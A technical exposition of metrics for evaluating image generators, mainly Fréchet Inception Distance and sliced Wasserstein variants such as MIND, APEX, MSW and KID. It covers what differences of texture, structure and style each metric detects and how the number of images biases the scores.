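The batch-variety signal gives the network that judges images a measure of how much those in a training batch differ, which pushes the generator towards more variety. Adding it lowered the average score from 8.07 to 7.04, where lower is better. But the score at the finest level got much worse, while the score at the coarsest level fell by half. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the images had improved a little at every level. Karras and colleagues deliberately stopped all but the finished run early, so these scores come from half-trained models, but they show why a single average is a poor substitute for the separate scores.

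### SWD on network features

The same calculation works on the output of a neural network. Heitz and colleagues used it to make one image match the texture of another. They ran both images through VGG-19, a network trained to recognize objects, and treated the feature vector at each position as a data point. Each set of points comes from one image, so the method compares two single images. The points don't include their positions, so the method could not reproduce a checkerboard until Heitz and colleagues added a coordinate that marked the dark and light squares.

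To evaluate generators, researchers use one vector per image. The Monge Inception Distance (MIND) of Berthet and colleagues starts from the same Inception-v3 vectors as FID and replaces the Gaussian formula with SWD:

$$\mathrm{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|x^{(l)}_{(i)}-y^{(l)}_{(i)}\big|^2,$$

with d = 2,048 features, n images per set and M directions. The authors recommend 5,000 images and found 100 to 1,000 directions sufficient.

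Comparing sorted values can reveal differences that FID misses. For example, a single feature might have values {−1, −1, 1, 1} in one set and {−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41} in the other. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0. The gaps between the sorted values are 0.41, 1, 1 and 0.41, and the mean squared gap is 0.59.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary generators. Berthet and colleagues also tested a "sliced FID", which projects the features the same way but compares only the mean and standard deviation along each direction. It ranked five stages of a model's training about as well as MIND did. For that task, most of the benefit over FID probably came from slicing rather than from comparing the full shapes of the projected distributions.

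The factor 3d, about 6,000, was chosen by comparing MIND with FID on ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide. It brings MIND's values close to those of FID, which was meant to encourage people to adopt MIND. When one set is a shifted copy of the other, SW₂² is the squared shift divided by d. The d in the factor cancels this dilution exactly, so MIND is three times the FID.

The relation between FID and MIND is quite different for changes in spread. If all 2,048 features are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1 and the variance of one doubles, FID rises by 0.17 and MIND by about 0.001. Real Inception features vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces this imbalance for the dominant directions. Two models with the same FID can still have quite different MIND scores, depending on whether their errors are in the averages or in the spread, so similar magnitudes on one dataset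 do not make the metrics interchangeable.

*APEX* (Assumption-free Projection-based Embedding eXamination) also uses slicing, but with a different feature extractor. One variant uses CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The other uses DINOv2, trained on images without captions or labels. The DINOv2 variant takes a vector of 1,024 numbers from each of an early, a middle and a late layer, because early layers respond more to texture and late ones to content. It scales the three vectors to the same length so that the late layer can't dominate, then joins them.

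The same paper proves a theorem about how many directions are enough. For a guarantee that covers every possible pair of sets at once, the required number grows with the number of images and with the *intrinsic dimension* of the features, which is the number of independent ways in which they vary. It doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector. The theorem doesn't explain the choice of 512 directions. Even for just one pair of sets, the inequality in the proof would require nearly 300,000 directions to keep the error of the squared CLIP distance below 0.01 with 95% confidence, because it allows for the worst case. The paper says that the theorem can't supply a number in practice, and it reports tests with between 10 and 20,000 directions instead.

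*APEX* also summarizes a study by Kwon, Yang and Chae (2026), *Evaluating image generation models via sliced Wasserstein distance*, which changed the mix of image classes in a set and compared metrics on CLIP features. SWD detected small changes in the mix. Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from similarities between pairs of images, also detected them, but only with a suitable setting for how quickly similarity falls off with distance, a setting SWD does not have.

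Sliced Wasserstein Distance is also faster to compute than FID. With 512 directions and up to 10,000 images, the distance calculation in *APEX* takes 3 to 70 milliseconds, while FID takes 11 to 19 seconds, mostly for the matrix square root. This shortens the whole evaluation only slightly, because generating the images and extracting their features takes much longer than either calculation.

### Fixed filters instead of random directions

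The multi-scale sliced Wasserstein distance (MSW) of Haouchat and colleagues works on pixels again, but replaces random directions with filters from the *discrete cosine transform*, a set of striped and chequered patterns. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so two random directions often measure much the same thing. The filters reduce this overlap because their responses to natural images are nearly uncorrelated.

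A grid of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 such patterns, and MSW uses all but the constant one. It applies each pattern along three colour axes: overall lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. This gives 72 filters. Adding the constant pattern on each axis would cover all 75 dimensions of a colour patch. To capture larger patterns, MSW blurs the image, halves its size and applies the same filters again. It uses three scales for 32-pixel images and six for 256-pixel images.

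Each filter slides over the image and returns a value at every position. MSW pools these values from all positions and all images in a set, then compares the pooled lists for the two sets by sorting. A single 256-pixel image supplies more than 60,000 values per filter at the finest scale, whereas whole-image SWD gets one value per image and direction. MSW can therefore work with few images, though values from the same picture are far from independent. The final score is

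$$\mathrm{MSW}=\Big(\sum_q\lambda_q\,W_2^2(\mu_q,\nu_q)\Big)^{1/2},$$

where q runs over all combinations of filter, colour axis and scale, and μ_q and ν_q are the pooled distributions. The weights λ_q add up to 1. They give less weight to coarse scales, which have fewer positions, and bring all filters to a comparable range using a fixed collection of natural images. In practice, the authors also correct the estimate for sampling bias.

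When Haouchat and colleagues replaced the fixed filters with random ones, the metric no longer detected faint noise in photographs of faces. Fixed filters also make the score easier to interpret, because each term in the sum measures one pattern, colour axis and scale. For example, a large term for fine red–green stripes points to a specific fault.

But fixed filters bring back the problem of the square. MSW compares each filter's responses separately, so it can't detect a change in how the responses of two filters vary together. If the two axes of the square were its only filters, the distance between A and B would be zero. MSW is therefore a *pseudometric*, meaning that a score of zero doesn't prove that the distributions are equal. MSW also leaves out the constant pattern, and the weights of every remaining filter add up to zero. Adding the same amount of red to every pixel of every generated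 image therefore leaves MSW unchanged, however large the amount.

### Reporting an SWD value

Readers can learn very little from a reported "SWD of 3" unless the paper also states the version, the patch size or feature extractor, the number of projections and the scaling. Even for the four corners of the square, the value depends on convention. With p = 1, the average gap over all directions is 0.75. With p = 2, the distance is 0.85, or 0.73 without the square root. Multiplying the p = 1 value by 1,000, as Karras and colleagues do with their scores, gives 746. Multiplying the squared p = 2 distance by 3d, as in MIND, gives 4.4.

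Published scores differ in the same way. *Realistic River Image Synthesis using Deep Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) computes SWD on Laplacian pyramids and reports values such as 0.01337 and 0.00322. Multiplied by 1,000, these become 13.37 and 3.22, which look like the scores for celebrity faces. The two sets of scores would be comparable only if the patches, normalization and projections were also the same, and even then the reference images would differ, since one set shows rivers and the other shows faces.

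Patch size changes what the score measures, since a larger patch captures more structure but its extra dimensions dilute differences between the image sets. The number of projections affects the random error. Researchers who compare several models can reduce that error by using the same random directions for all of them, so that a lucky draw doesn't favour one model.

Changing only the feature extractor can change the scale of the distance by more than a factor of ten. *APEX* reports a distance of 0.036 between two random subsets of the same COCO photographs with CLIP features, and 0.0014 with DINOv2 features.

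## Which differences of style, texture and structure each metric registers

A difference in style, texture or structure between two image sets affects FID or SWD only if it changes the feature vectors or patches that the metric compares and the comparison preserves that change. Neither metric has a separate term for any of these properties.

### Texture

Texture is easier to capture than style or structure because it consists of local statistics. In 1962 Julesz conjectured that two textures look the same, or nearly so, if they share a set of local statistics that the human visual system measures. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) found some support for this idea in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*. They trained a network to describe textures such as grass or bark with 512 numbers, then generated new images with matching numbers. These images looked as good as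 or better than those from an older model with 176,640 statistics. If a few hundred local statistics can reproduce a texture, a metric that compares small patches should register most changes of texture.

In patch SWD, details of different sizes show up at different levels. A smooth blue sky has values near zero at the finer levels, while film grain, brush hairs and sharp edges do not. At the 16-pixel level, shrinking the picture has averaged away the grain and left large areas of colour. A 7-pixel patch at this level can cover dark hair beside a pale cheek, or sea above sand, so the level also reflects some of the layout.

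Piening and Beinert (2025), in *Slicing Wasserstein over Wasserstein via Functional Optimal Transport*, tested a patch-based distance on artificial textures made from Perlin noise, which adds up layers of random pattern. The lacunarity setting controls how much finer each layer is than the last, and the persistence setting controls how strongly the finer layers show. They compared a reference batch of 32 images with batches in which they varied one setting. Each 64-pixel-wide image supplied 3,249 overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The patch-based distance was lowest at the reference setting, and it separated the other settings more clearly than a Wasserstein distance between whole images did.

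This is good evidence for comparing patches, but it doesn't test patch SWD directly, because Piening and Beinert's distance groups patches by image, while patch SWD pools the patches from all images. Inception features also registered these textures. The Kernel Inception Distance, which compares such features by their pairwise similarities, gave results in line with the patch-based distance.

### Noise, blur, checkerboards and shading

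Haouchat and colleagues measured how faint a change each metric can detect. They tested their own MSW, a pixel metric with fixed filters, against FID, convolutional SWD and CMMD, which compares CLIP feature vectors by their pairwise similarities.

Their detection rule allows for chance. They draw two sets of N images from the same collection, A and A_ε, and alter every image in the second by an amount ε. They also compute the distance between many pairs of unaltered sets, and take as their cutoff t the value that 95% of these distances stay below. The power of a metric D is then

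$$\mathrm{power}_D(\varepsilon,N)=\mathbb{P}\big[D(A,A_\varepsilon)>t\big],$$

the probability that the altered set exceeds the cutoff. The detection threshold is the smallest ε with a power of at least 80% when each set has 500 images. For MSW they used a statistical test that doesn't need the unaltered pairs.

These are some of the thresholds, where a lower threshold means greater sensitivity. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and blur width is in pixels.

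| Change | Images | FID | CMMD | Convolutional SWD | MSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Faces, 32 px | 0.01 | 0.0025 | Not detected | 0.0005 |
| Gaussian blur | Faces, 32 px | 0.33 | 0.22 | Not detected | 0.10 |
| Grey checkerboard | COCO, 512 px | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Red–green checkerboard | COCO, 512 px | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Smooth shading | COCO, 512 px | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
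| Constant red–green offset | Faces, 32 px | 0.08 | 0.02 | Not reported | Not detected |

MSW detected noise of about an eighth of one grey level. Most of this sensitivity comes from its colour filters. Unaltered faces vary little along the red–green and blue–yellow axes, so even faint noise noticeably widens the distribution of the filters' responses.

The checkerboards imitate a fault that generators often leave when they enlarge an image internally. The pattern pushes the response of MSW's finest filter up at one pixel and down at the next, which splits the histogram of responses in two. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs 256 pixels wide, Haouchat and colleagues added a red–green checkerboard with an ε of 0.02, which changes each of the two channels by less than four levels out of 255. MSW detected it in every run with 128 or more images per set. CMMD and convolutional SWD detected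 it only with the largest sets, and FID did not detect it at any set size.

Resizing the photographs for the networks removes more than half of the pattern's amplitude, which explains part of this failure. FID can register a stronger pattern, as it did on COCO at eight times the amplitude.

MSW did worse on changes spread over the whole picture. CMMD detected shading, a slow variation in brightness with one to three cycles across the image, at half the amplitude that MSW required. This is probably because only the coarse scales contain such slow variation, and each image supplies few positions at those scales. The constant offset, which made every face slightly redder and less green, did not change MSW at any strength, as the design of its filters implies.

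Some differences between metrics come from the statistical test. When Haouchat and colleagues ran the other metrics' features through MSW's test, convolutional SWD detected all ten changes in their main comparison, including the noise and blur it had missed earlier. MSW still had the lowest threshold for nine of the ten.

They also removed fine detail from one set of photographs and doubled it in another, so that both sets were equally far from the originals in true Wasserstein distance. MSW rose in both cases. FID and CMMD rose when detail was removed but not when it was doubled, so they might not penalize a generator that over-sharpens its textures. This part of the evidence is less reliable because doubling the detail pushed pixel values out of range, and they had to rescale those images for FID and CMMD.

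A lower threshold isn't always an advantage. People can't see noise of an eighth of a grey level, and a metric that sensitive may also respond to differences in file compression or camera noise that don't matter for the intended use.

### Object classes

The results reverse when the sets differ in what they depict. Haouchat and colleagues sorted COCO photographs by their largest object, kept the 14 most common classes, and tested all 91 pairs, such as horses against buses. The median number of images per set needed to tell two classes apart was 8 for FID and CMMD, 32 for MSW and 64 for convolutional SWD. MSW did not separate cars from trucks even with 256 images per set, whereas CMMD did with 32 and FID with 64. MSW needed 256 images per set to separate either buses or trains from trucks.

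Photographs of different objects also differ in their backgrounds and textures, so even a metric with no learned features can separate the other 90 pairs. Toilets are in bathrooms, with smooth walls and even light, and MSW distinguished them from trains or motorcycles with 8 images. FID could also have relied on these differences, so its success on these pairs doesn't prove that it recognized the objects. FID needed 32 images to distinguish aeroplanes from dining tables, while MSW needed 16.

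Image sets can differ in pixel statistics because they differ in content, so a rise in MSW or patch SWD does not prove that the texture is faulty.

### Structure and pooling over positions

Because patch SWD doesn't record where its patches come from, the only structure it can register is whatever fits inside a single patch.

FID also loses information about where each feature appears in the image, because the network averages each feature over an 8-by-8 grid and any rearrangement of the 64 values has the same average. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) therefore uses the grids from before this averaging to map which parts of an image affect FID.

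However, each of the 64 values already depends on a large region of the image, and may respond to an arrangement of parts. For example, a feature that responds to two eyes above a mouth would still distinguish a face from a jumble after averaging, though the average wouldn't record where the face was. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) provides some evidence that networks learn such arrangements. It reports that moving intermediate features to distant positions generally lowered recognition accuracy, while swapping only neighbouring ones lowered it much less. How much structure FID registers therefore depends on what the layers before the final averaging have learned to detect.

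### Texture and shape in ImageNet networks

An experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) suggested that networks trained on ImageNet learn mostly texture. People and four networks sorted 1,280 images into 16 categories. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a common recognition network, chose the texture 77.9% of the time, and GoogLeNet, an early member of the Inception family, did so 68.8% of the time.

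The training images were at least part of the cause. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object, the share of its answers that followed shape rather than texture rose from 22% to 81%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They point out that the borrowed "textures" included contours and pieces of objects, and filled the background as well as the object, which gave the texture answer more area. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

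Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

| What they did to the image | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled a 3 × 3 grid of tiles | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Shuffled a 6 × 6 grid of tiles | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Smoothed away texture but kept edges | 98% | 80% | 87% |
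| Removed colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

Shuffling the smaller tiles reduced the basic network's performance by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Removing texture reduced performance about as much as shuffling the larger tiles.

The two papers differ on whether to call the local information texture or shape, but in both the network depends less than people do on the overall arrangement of an object. This is only indirect evidence about FID, because neither experiment used Inception-v3 and both measured the networks' labels, not the features FID compares.

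### Recognition features and appearance

*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* goes further and argues that recognition features are unsuitable for judging appearance. Its argument treats an image as semantic content S plus appearance A, with F for the feature vector. With I for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another,

$$I(S,A;F)=I(S;F)+I(A;F\mid S).$$

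The first term on the right is the information the features carry about content, and the second is the information they carry about appearance once the content is known. Training a network to recognize objects raises the first term. According to the paper, it also lowers the second, because a cat should get the same label whether the photograph is sharp or soft. The paper adds that no function of an image can contain more information about the image's quality than the image itself.

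The last point is true but proves little, because it applies equally to the image codes that the paper proposes as an alternative and doesn't show how much information a given network loses. The claim about training is more useful. It seems to conflict with the finding that networks rely on texture, but both can be true if networks keep the kinds of appearance that help identify objects, such as fur or bark, and suppress those that vary freely within a class, such as faint noise or tint. The results on noise and checkerboards fit this explanation.

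The same paper also collected expert ratings of generated images in 62 visual forms, and found that FID agreed with the experts much less on forms such as sketches and collages than on photographic ones. This suggests that FID is less reliable for comparing drawing styles.

### Three thought experiments

The following cases apply these findings to changes a person would notice at once. The outcomes are predictions unless a test is named.

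**Shuffled tiles.** Cut each 128-pixel image into a 4-by-4 grid of tiles, each 32 pixels wide, and shuffle the tiles differently in every image, which destroys the structure but not the texture. In patch SWD, a patch keeps its content only if it lies entirely within one tile. A tile 32 pixels wide has room for 26 positions of a 7-pixel patch along each side, so four tiles have 104, out of 122 positions across the whole image. Squaring 104/122 gives the share of intact patches, about 73%. At coarser levels the tiles shrink but the patches don't:

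| Level | Tile width at that level | Patches that lie within one tile |
|---|---|---|
| 128 px | 32 px | 73% |
| 64 px | 16 px | 48% |
| 32 px | 8 px | 9% |
| 16 px | 4 px | 0% |

These shares are slightly too high, because building the pyramid blurs pixels across the seams. Patch SWD should rise most at the coarse levels, where it detects the broken layout. At the finest level, any rise would come mainly from the hard edges between tiles, and a shuffle that hid the seams could leave the score at that level almost unchanged.

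FID should rise too, and more for small tiles than for large ones, judging by how much accuracy ResNet-50 lost in each case. But the shuffled set might still be recognizable as a version of its source. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes a network that could tell which dataset an image came from with 82% accuracy. Shuffling patches 16 pixels wide hardly reduced that accuracy, while shuffling single pixels reduced it drastically. The block-shuffling test in the code-distribution paper used that paper's own metric, which rose steadily with the damage, so it doesn't settle how FID would behave.

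Sliced Wasserstein distance can change little when the brushwork is correct but the anatomy is wrong. For example, a generator might paint foxes in flawless watercolour but give each one a fifth leg. Every small piece of the extra leg looks like a piece of an ordinary leg. If the leg replaces background in 3% of the finest patches, a transport plan can leave the other 97% unchanged. Ignoring normalization, the distance with p = 1 is then at most 3% of the distance between the patches that disappeared and the leg patches that replaced them. The coarse levels should respond more, since each patch covers much more of the animal, but they still can't capture the number of legs if those legs don't fit into one patch.

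The prediction for FID is less certain. Averaging over the 64 grid positions divides an effect confined to one position by 64, and a fox with five legs still has the fur, ears and snout that identify a fox. But a fault that occurs in every image shifts the mean of the set in a consistent direction, which FID can detect with enough images. FID would most likely rise slightly, perhaps less than it would for a mild blur, even though viewers would mind the blur much less.

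Karras and colleagues' finished method had the lowest patch SWD in their comparison, but they wrote that it still had trouble with constraints such as keeping straight objects straight.

**The same drawings in a different palette.** If every pixel gets the same tint, patch SWD should stay at zero, apart from any effect of pixels already at full brightness, because normalizing each colour channel removes the shift. The constant-offset test already confirmed this for MSW. In that test, FID first detected the offset at 0.08, or about 14 levels out of 255 more red and 14 less green, and CMMD detected an offset a quarter that size. The test used photographs of faces, so the thresholds for drawings could be quite different.

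Suppose a drawing with equal areas of black and yellow is redrawn in red and green. As pairs of red and green values, the first drawing has (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the second has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each channel has the same mean and spread in both drawings, so normalization doesn't hide the change. The two sets of pairs lie on different diagonals of a square, so they differ under random projections that mix the two channels. Patch SWD should therefore rise clearly. FID should also rise, but perhaps by less than a viewer would expect, since ResNet-50 lost only 8% of its accuracy when colour was removed altogether.

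### What a claim of stylistic similarity can mean

Local statistics contain much of what people call style, including brushwork, line quality and grain. Heitz and colleagues repainted one picture in the style of another by starting from the first and using SWD to match its network features to those of the second, without a separate term to preserve the content. Typical composition is only partly local, and a change of palette can leave some of the metrics unaffected.

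Neither FID nor SWD measures style alone, because the statistics they compare also change with the subject. If the reference set contains watercolour foxes, a set of watercolour boats will differ from it in fur, outlines and areas of blue, and both scores will rise even if the same painter made all the pictures. A score can also stay low when the style changes, if the change doesn't affect the measured statistics. A uniform tint, for example, doesn't affect patch SWD.

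On its own, a low patch SWD is evidence that two sets have similar distributions of small patches at the scales tested, and a low FID is evidence only that their Inception features have similar means and covariances. Before calling either result "stylistic similarity", a researcher has to show that the score depends on style when content varies. One way is to compare a set of watercolour foxes with two other sets of the same size, ink drawings of foxes and watercolours of boats. If the ink foxes are closer to the watercolour foxes, the score depends more on subject than on style, at least for these pictures. If the watercolour boats are closer, the researcher has some grounds for using the score to compare these two styles.

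## How the number of images changes the scores

The sets of watercolour foxes and boats must be the same size because both FID and SWD depend on the number of images. With few images, even two samples from the same collection can seem far apart.

### Bias and noise

A limited number of images causes both noise, the random variation in the score from one draw of images to the next, and bias, the error that remains after averaging over many draws. FID's bias is upward, and it can be much larger than the noise. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 100,000 points from a Gaussian with 5,000 features, whose true Fréchet distance from the reference was 5. Over 50 repeats, the usual formula gave an average of 37.86, more than seven times the true value, with a standard deviation of only 0.014. Close agreement between repeats therefore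 doesn't show that an FID score is accurate.

### Why two samples of one collection score above zero

Suppose someone draws m images and then n more from the same collection, so that the true FID between the two sources is zero. Take a single feature with variance σ². The average of m independent values has variance σ²/m, the average of n values has variance σ²/n, and the difference between the two averages has variance σ²(1/m + 1/n). That difference is zero on average, so its variance is also its expected square. Adding up all the features gives

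$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\|^2=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\Big(\frac1m+\frac1n\Big),$$

which is above zero for any finite sets, unless every image has the same features. If beaches have a total variance of 6, as in the toy example, two random sets of four will have a squared difference in means of 6 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 3 on average. With 5,000 beaches in each set it falls to 0.0024.

Errors in the estimated covariances usually raise FID more than errors in the means. The covariance term, like the mean term, can't be negative, so it rises whether a sample is too spread out or too narrow, and FID estimates 2.1 million variances and covariances from the same images. If the 2,048 features were independent, each with variance 1, and the reference statistics had no error, sampling error in 50,000 images from a perfect generator would add about 0.04 to FID through the means and about 21 through the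 covariances. Real Inception features are correlated, which makes the bias much smaller than that. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that in the worst case the bias grows with d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images, so doubling the number of features can require four times as many images.

Sets of fewer than about 2,048 images cause a further problem because n feature vectors can spread out in at most n − 1 directions, just as three points in a room always lie on a flat plane. A set of 500 images therefore has zero variance in at least 1,549 of the 2,048 directions, however varied the generator is, and FID counts the missing spread as an error. Berthet and colleagues point out that the covariance matrix is *rank-deficient* in this way whenever the number of images is no larger than the number of features. Having more than 2,048 images doesn't guarantee an accurate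 score. *What FID Hides* (Hao Chen, 2026) reports an FID of 19.5 between two sets of real images, with 2,500 images per set and no missing directions.

### What real photographs score

Several papers have compared real images with other real images from the same source. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) did so for three datasets. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) compared random subsets of ImageNet's training photographs with statistics from the full training set of 1.2 million.

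| Real images | Number of images | FID | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two real sets | 2,000 per set | 24.3 | Hao Chen |
| CIFAR-10, two real sets | 25,000 per set | 1.99 | Hao Chen |
| CIFAR-10, training against test images | 10,000 per set | About 8.1 | Bińkowski and colleagues |
| LSUN bedrooms, test images | 25,000 per set | 2.49 | Bińkowski and colleagues |
| CelebA faces, test images | 25,000 per set | 2.25 | Bińkowski and colleagues |
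| ImageNet at 64 px, held-out images | 512 per set | 58.6 | Hao Chen |
| ImageNet subset against full training set | 10,000 | 4.13 | Vashist and colleagues |
| ImageNet subset against full training set | 30,000 | 1.37 | Vashist and colleagues |
| ImageNet subset against full training set | 50,000 | 0.85 | Vashist and colleagues |

The score multiplied by the number of images is about 49,000 for both of Hao Chen's CIFAR-10 results and between 41,000 and 43,000 for all three ImageNet subsets. The scores are therefore almost entirely bias, which is inversely proportional to the number of images.

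By that rule, CIFAR-10 should score about 4.9 with 10,000 images per set, but Bińkowski and colleagues got 8.1. The reason for the difference isn't clear. Evidently, a baseline taken from another paper is a poor substitute for one computed with the same images and software as the main result.

Vashist and colleagues correctly conclude from their subsets that a low FID doesn't prove that a model has learned the whole distribution, since less than 1% of the training photographs already scores 4.13. The fall from 4.13 to 0.85 comes from the larger number of images rather than better pictures, because every subset is an equally fair sample of ImageNet. Sample size alone could also account for about half of the FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. At 512 images, the baseline is so high that pictures of visual noise have scored lower.

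### Rankings at equal set sizes

The obvious remedy is to give every model the same number of images. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, argue that this isn't enough. FID is a curved function of averages over the generated images. Random errors in those averages cancel out over many draws, but their squares don't, and the curvature turns the squares into a systematic error. For N generated images,

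$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N]\approx\mathrm{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N},$$

where FID∞ is the score with unlimited generated images. The constant K depends on how the generator's own features vary, so two generators can have different biases at the same N.

Using too few images can reverse a ranking, as Bińkowski and colleagues show with a single-feature example. The reference is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One generator reproduces it perfectly, while another has a standard deviation of 0.9, so their true FIDs are 0 and 0.01. With ten images from each, the expected scores are 0.155 for the perfect generator and 0.140 for the faulty one. The faulty generator gets the lower (better) score because its values vary less, so its sample mean and standard deviation fluctuate less. Bińkowski and colleagues also constructed a case with 2,048 features in which even 50,000 samples reliably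 gave the wrong order.

Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/N, where N is the number of generated images, for two separately trained GANs of the same design. The lines cross, so which model scores better depends on N. Chong and Forsyth advise researchers never to compare generators by FID at a finite number of images.

That advice seems too strong for large gaps. Chen, Li and colleagues tested seven ImageNet generators with different designs. With 50,000 images, FID was too high by an average of 0.63, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the seven. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports a similar result for variants of diffusion sampling. Going from 50,000 images to 25,000 raised FID by an average of 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and left the ranking unchanged. Unequal bias could still determine the ranking of two models whose scores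 are a few hundredths apart, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of a whole point at 50,000 images.

Comparisons are much less reliable when the sets differ in size. In the test by Chen, Li and colleagues, the average error was 3.59 with 10,000 images, so a model scored on 10,000 images would have a disadvantage of about three points against one scored on 50,000.

### Extrapolating to unlimited images

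If FID follows a straight line in 1/N, the value at 1/N = 0 is the score without the bias. Chong and Forsyth's method for finding it takes four steps:

1. Generate 50,000 images and extract their features.
2. Choose 15 set sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000, and compute FID on a random selection of each size.
3. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores as a function of 1/N.
4. Read off the line's value at zero.

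Hao Chen's two CIFAR-10 baselines can serve as a quick check. The line through 24.3 at 1/2,000 and 1.99 at 1/25,000 reaches 0.05 at zero, close to the correct answer of 0. Chong and Forsyth also used 50,000 images to accurately predict the FID of 100,000 for every model they tried. They reduced the noise further by feeding the generators evenly spaced inputs from a Sobol sequence instead of ordinary random numbers. This requires control over the generator's random inputs, which users of a commercial image service usually don't have.

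A straight line is only an approximation, and Chen, Li and colleagues found cases where it fails badly. On the 5,000-feature Gaussian with a true distance of 5, it gave −9.13, an impossible value for a distance. They propose two alternatives. VALE fits a curve with more terms and gives the noisier points less weight, while RTD estimates the successive parts of the bias from separate batches of images. The average errors for the seven ImageNet generators, measured against an RTD estimate from 300,000 images, were:

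| Generated images | Ordinary FID | Straight-line FID∞ | VALE, second order | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

RTD is the most accurate of these at 50,000 images but useless at 10,000. None of these methods helps with a set of only 200 images. Chong and Forsyth fit their line by varying only the number of generated images, so any bias from a small reference set remains in the result.

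### The Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no estimator of FID can be unbiased for all distributions. Their response was a different metric, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It uses the same Inception features but compares images in pairs, with the similarity function

$$k(x,y)=\Big(\frac{x^\top y}{d}+1\Big)^3 .$$

KID is the average similarity between pairs of generated images, plus the average similarity between pairs of real images, minus twice the average similarity between a generated image and a real one. The first two averages exclude each image's similarity to itself, so if both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value and KID is zero on average at any set size. The similarity function is cubic, so KID responds to differences in skewness as well as in means and covariances.

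Tests show KID's lack of bias. In a comparison of CIFAR-10's training and test images, KID was already close to zero with 2,000 images per set, while FID was still large. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports both metrics on the same medical images, using a network trained on radiology. The Fréchet distance was a median 29% higher with 50 images per group than with 600, while the kernel distance did not change. This matters for fairness because the smallest demographic groups have the fewest images, so the Fréchet distance would make their generated images seem worse even if the generator treated every group alike.

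But an unbiased score can still be too noisy to be useful. Hao Chen simulated sets of 100 points with 100 features and shrank the spread of one set by 5% to 25%. KID detected the change less than a quarter of the time. FID wasn't very sensitive either. With 1,000 points, it detected a 5% shrinkage in only three quarters of trials. KID can also be negative, which is odd for a distance. *M3-Score* (2026), which uses a related kernel distance for radiology images, replaces negative values with zero, which adds a small upward bias.

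FID and KID often agree when the differences are large. Bińkowski and colleagues scored eight GANs on LSUN bedrooms with 25,000 images each, and both metrics gave the same ranking.

### Few images and few projections in SWD

SWD has sampling error from both the projections and the images. Using few projections adds only noise, because the directions are drawn at random and the average squared distance along them is an unbiased estimate of the average over all directions for the given images. Using few images adds both noise and bias. With one photograph in each set, SWD measures the gap between those two photographs, and using ten thousand directions would measure that gap more precisely without making it smaller.

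The formula for the means also gives a lower bound for SWD, because the squared Wasserstein distance along a direction can't be smaller than the squared difference in means along it. Averaging over all directions shows that two samples from the same distribution have an expected squared SWD of at least Tr(Σ)(1/m + 1/n)/d. SWD still needs fewer images than FID on the same features, possibly because it doesn't have to estimate a covariance matrix. Berthet and colleagues compared real ImageNet pictures with other real ones and with the output of a diffusion model. MIND, their version of SWD on Inception features, separated the two cases reliably with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000.

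Patch SWD uses about two million patches at each scale, but patches from the same image resemble one another, so 128 patches from one image provide much less information than 128 patches from different images. Papers that report patch SWD therefore still need to state the number of images.

Haouchat and colleagues correct the bias in MSW by subtracting an estimate of it. In the simplest form of their method, they split set A into blocks A₁ and A₂, and set B into B₁ and B₂. For each filter they compute

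$$U=\tfrac12\big[W_2^2(A_1,B_2)+W_2^2(A_2,B_1)\big]-\tfrac12\big[W_2^2(A_1,A_2)+W_2^2(B_1,B_2)\big].$$

The first bracket compares blocks from different sets, and the second compares blocks from the same set, with 16 blocks per set in practice. If A and B come from the same distribution, all four distances have the same expected value, so U is zero on average. The proof covers only equal distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that a distance above zero has exactly the right size.

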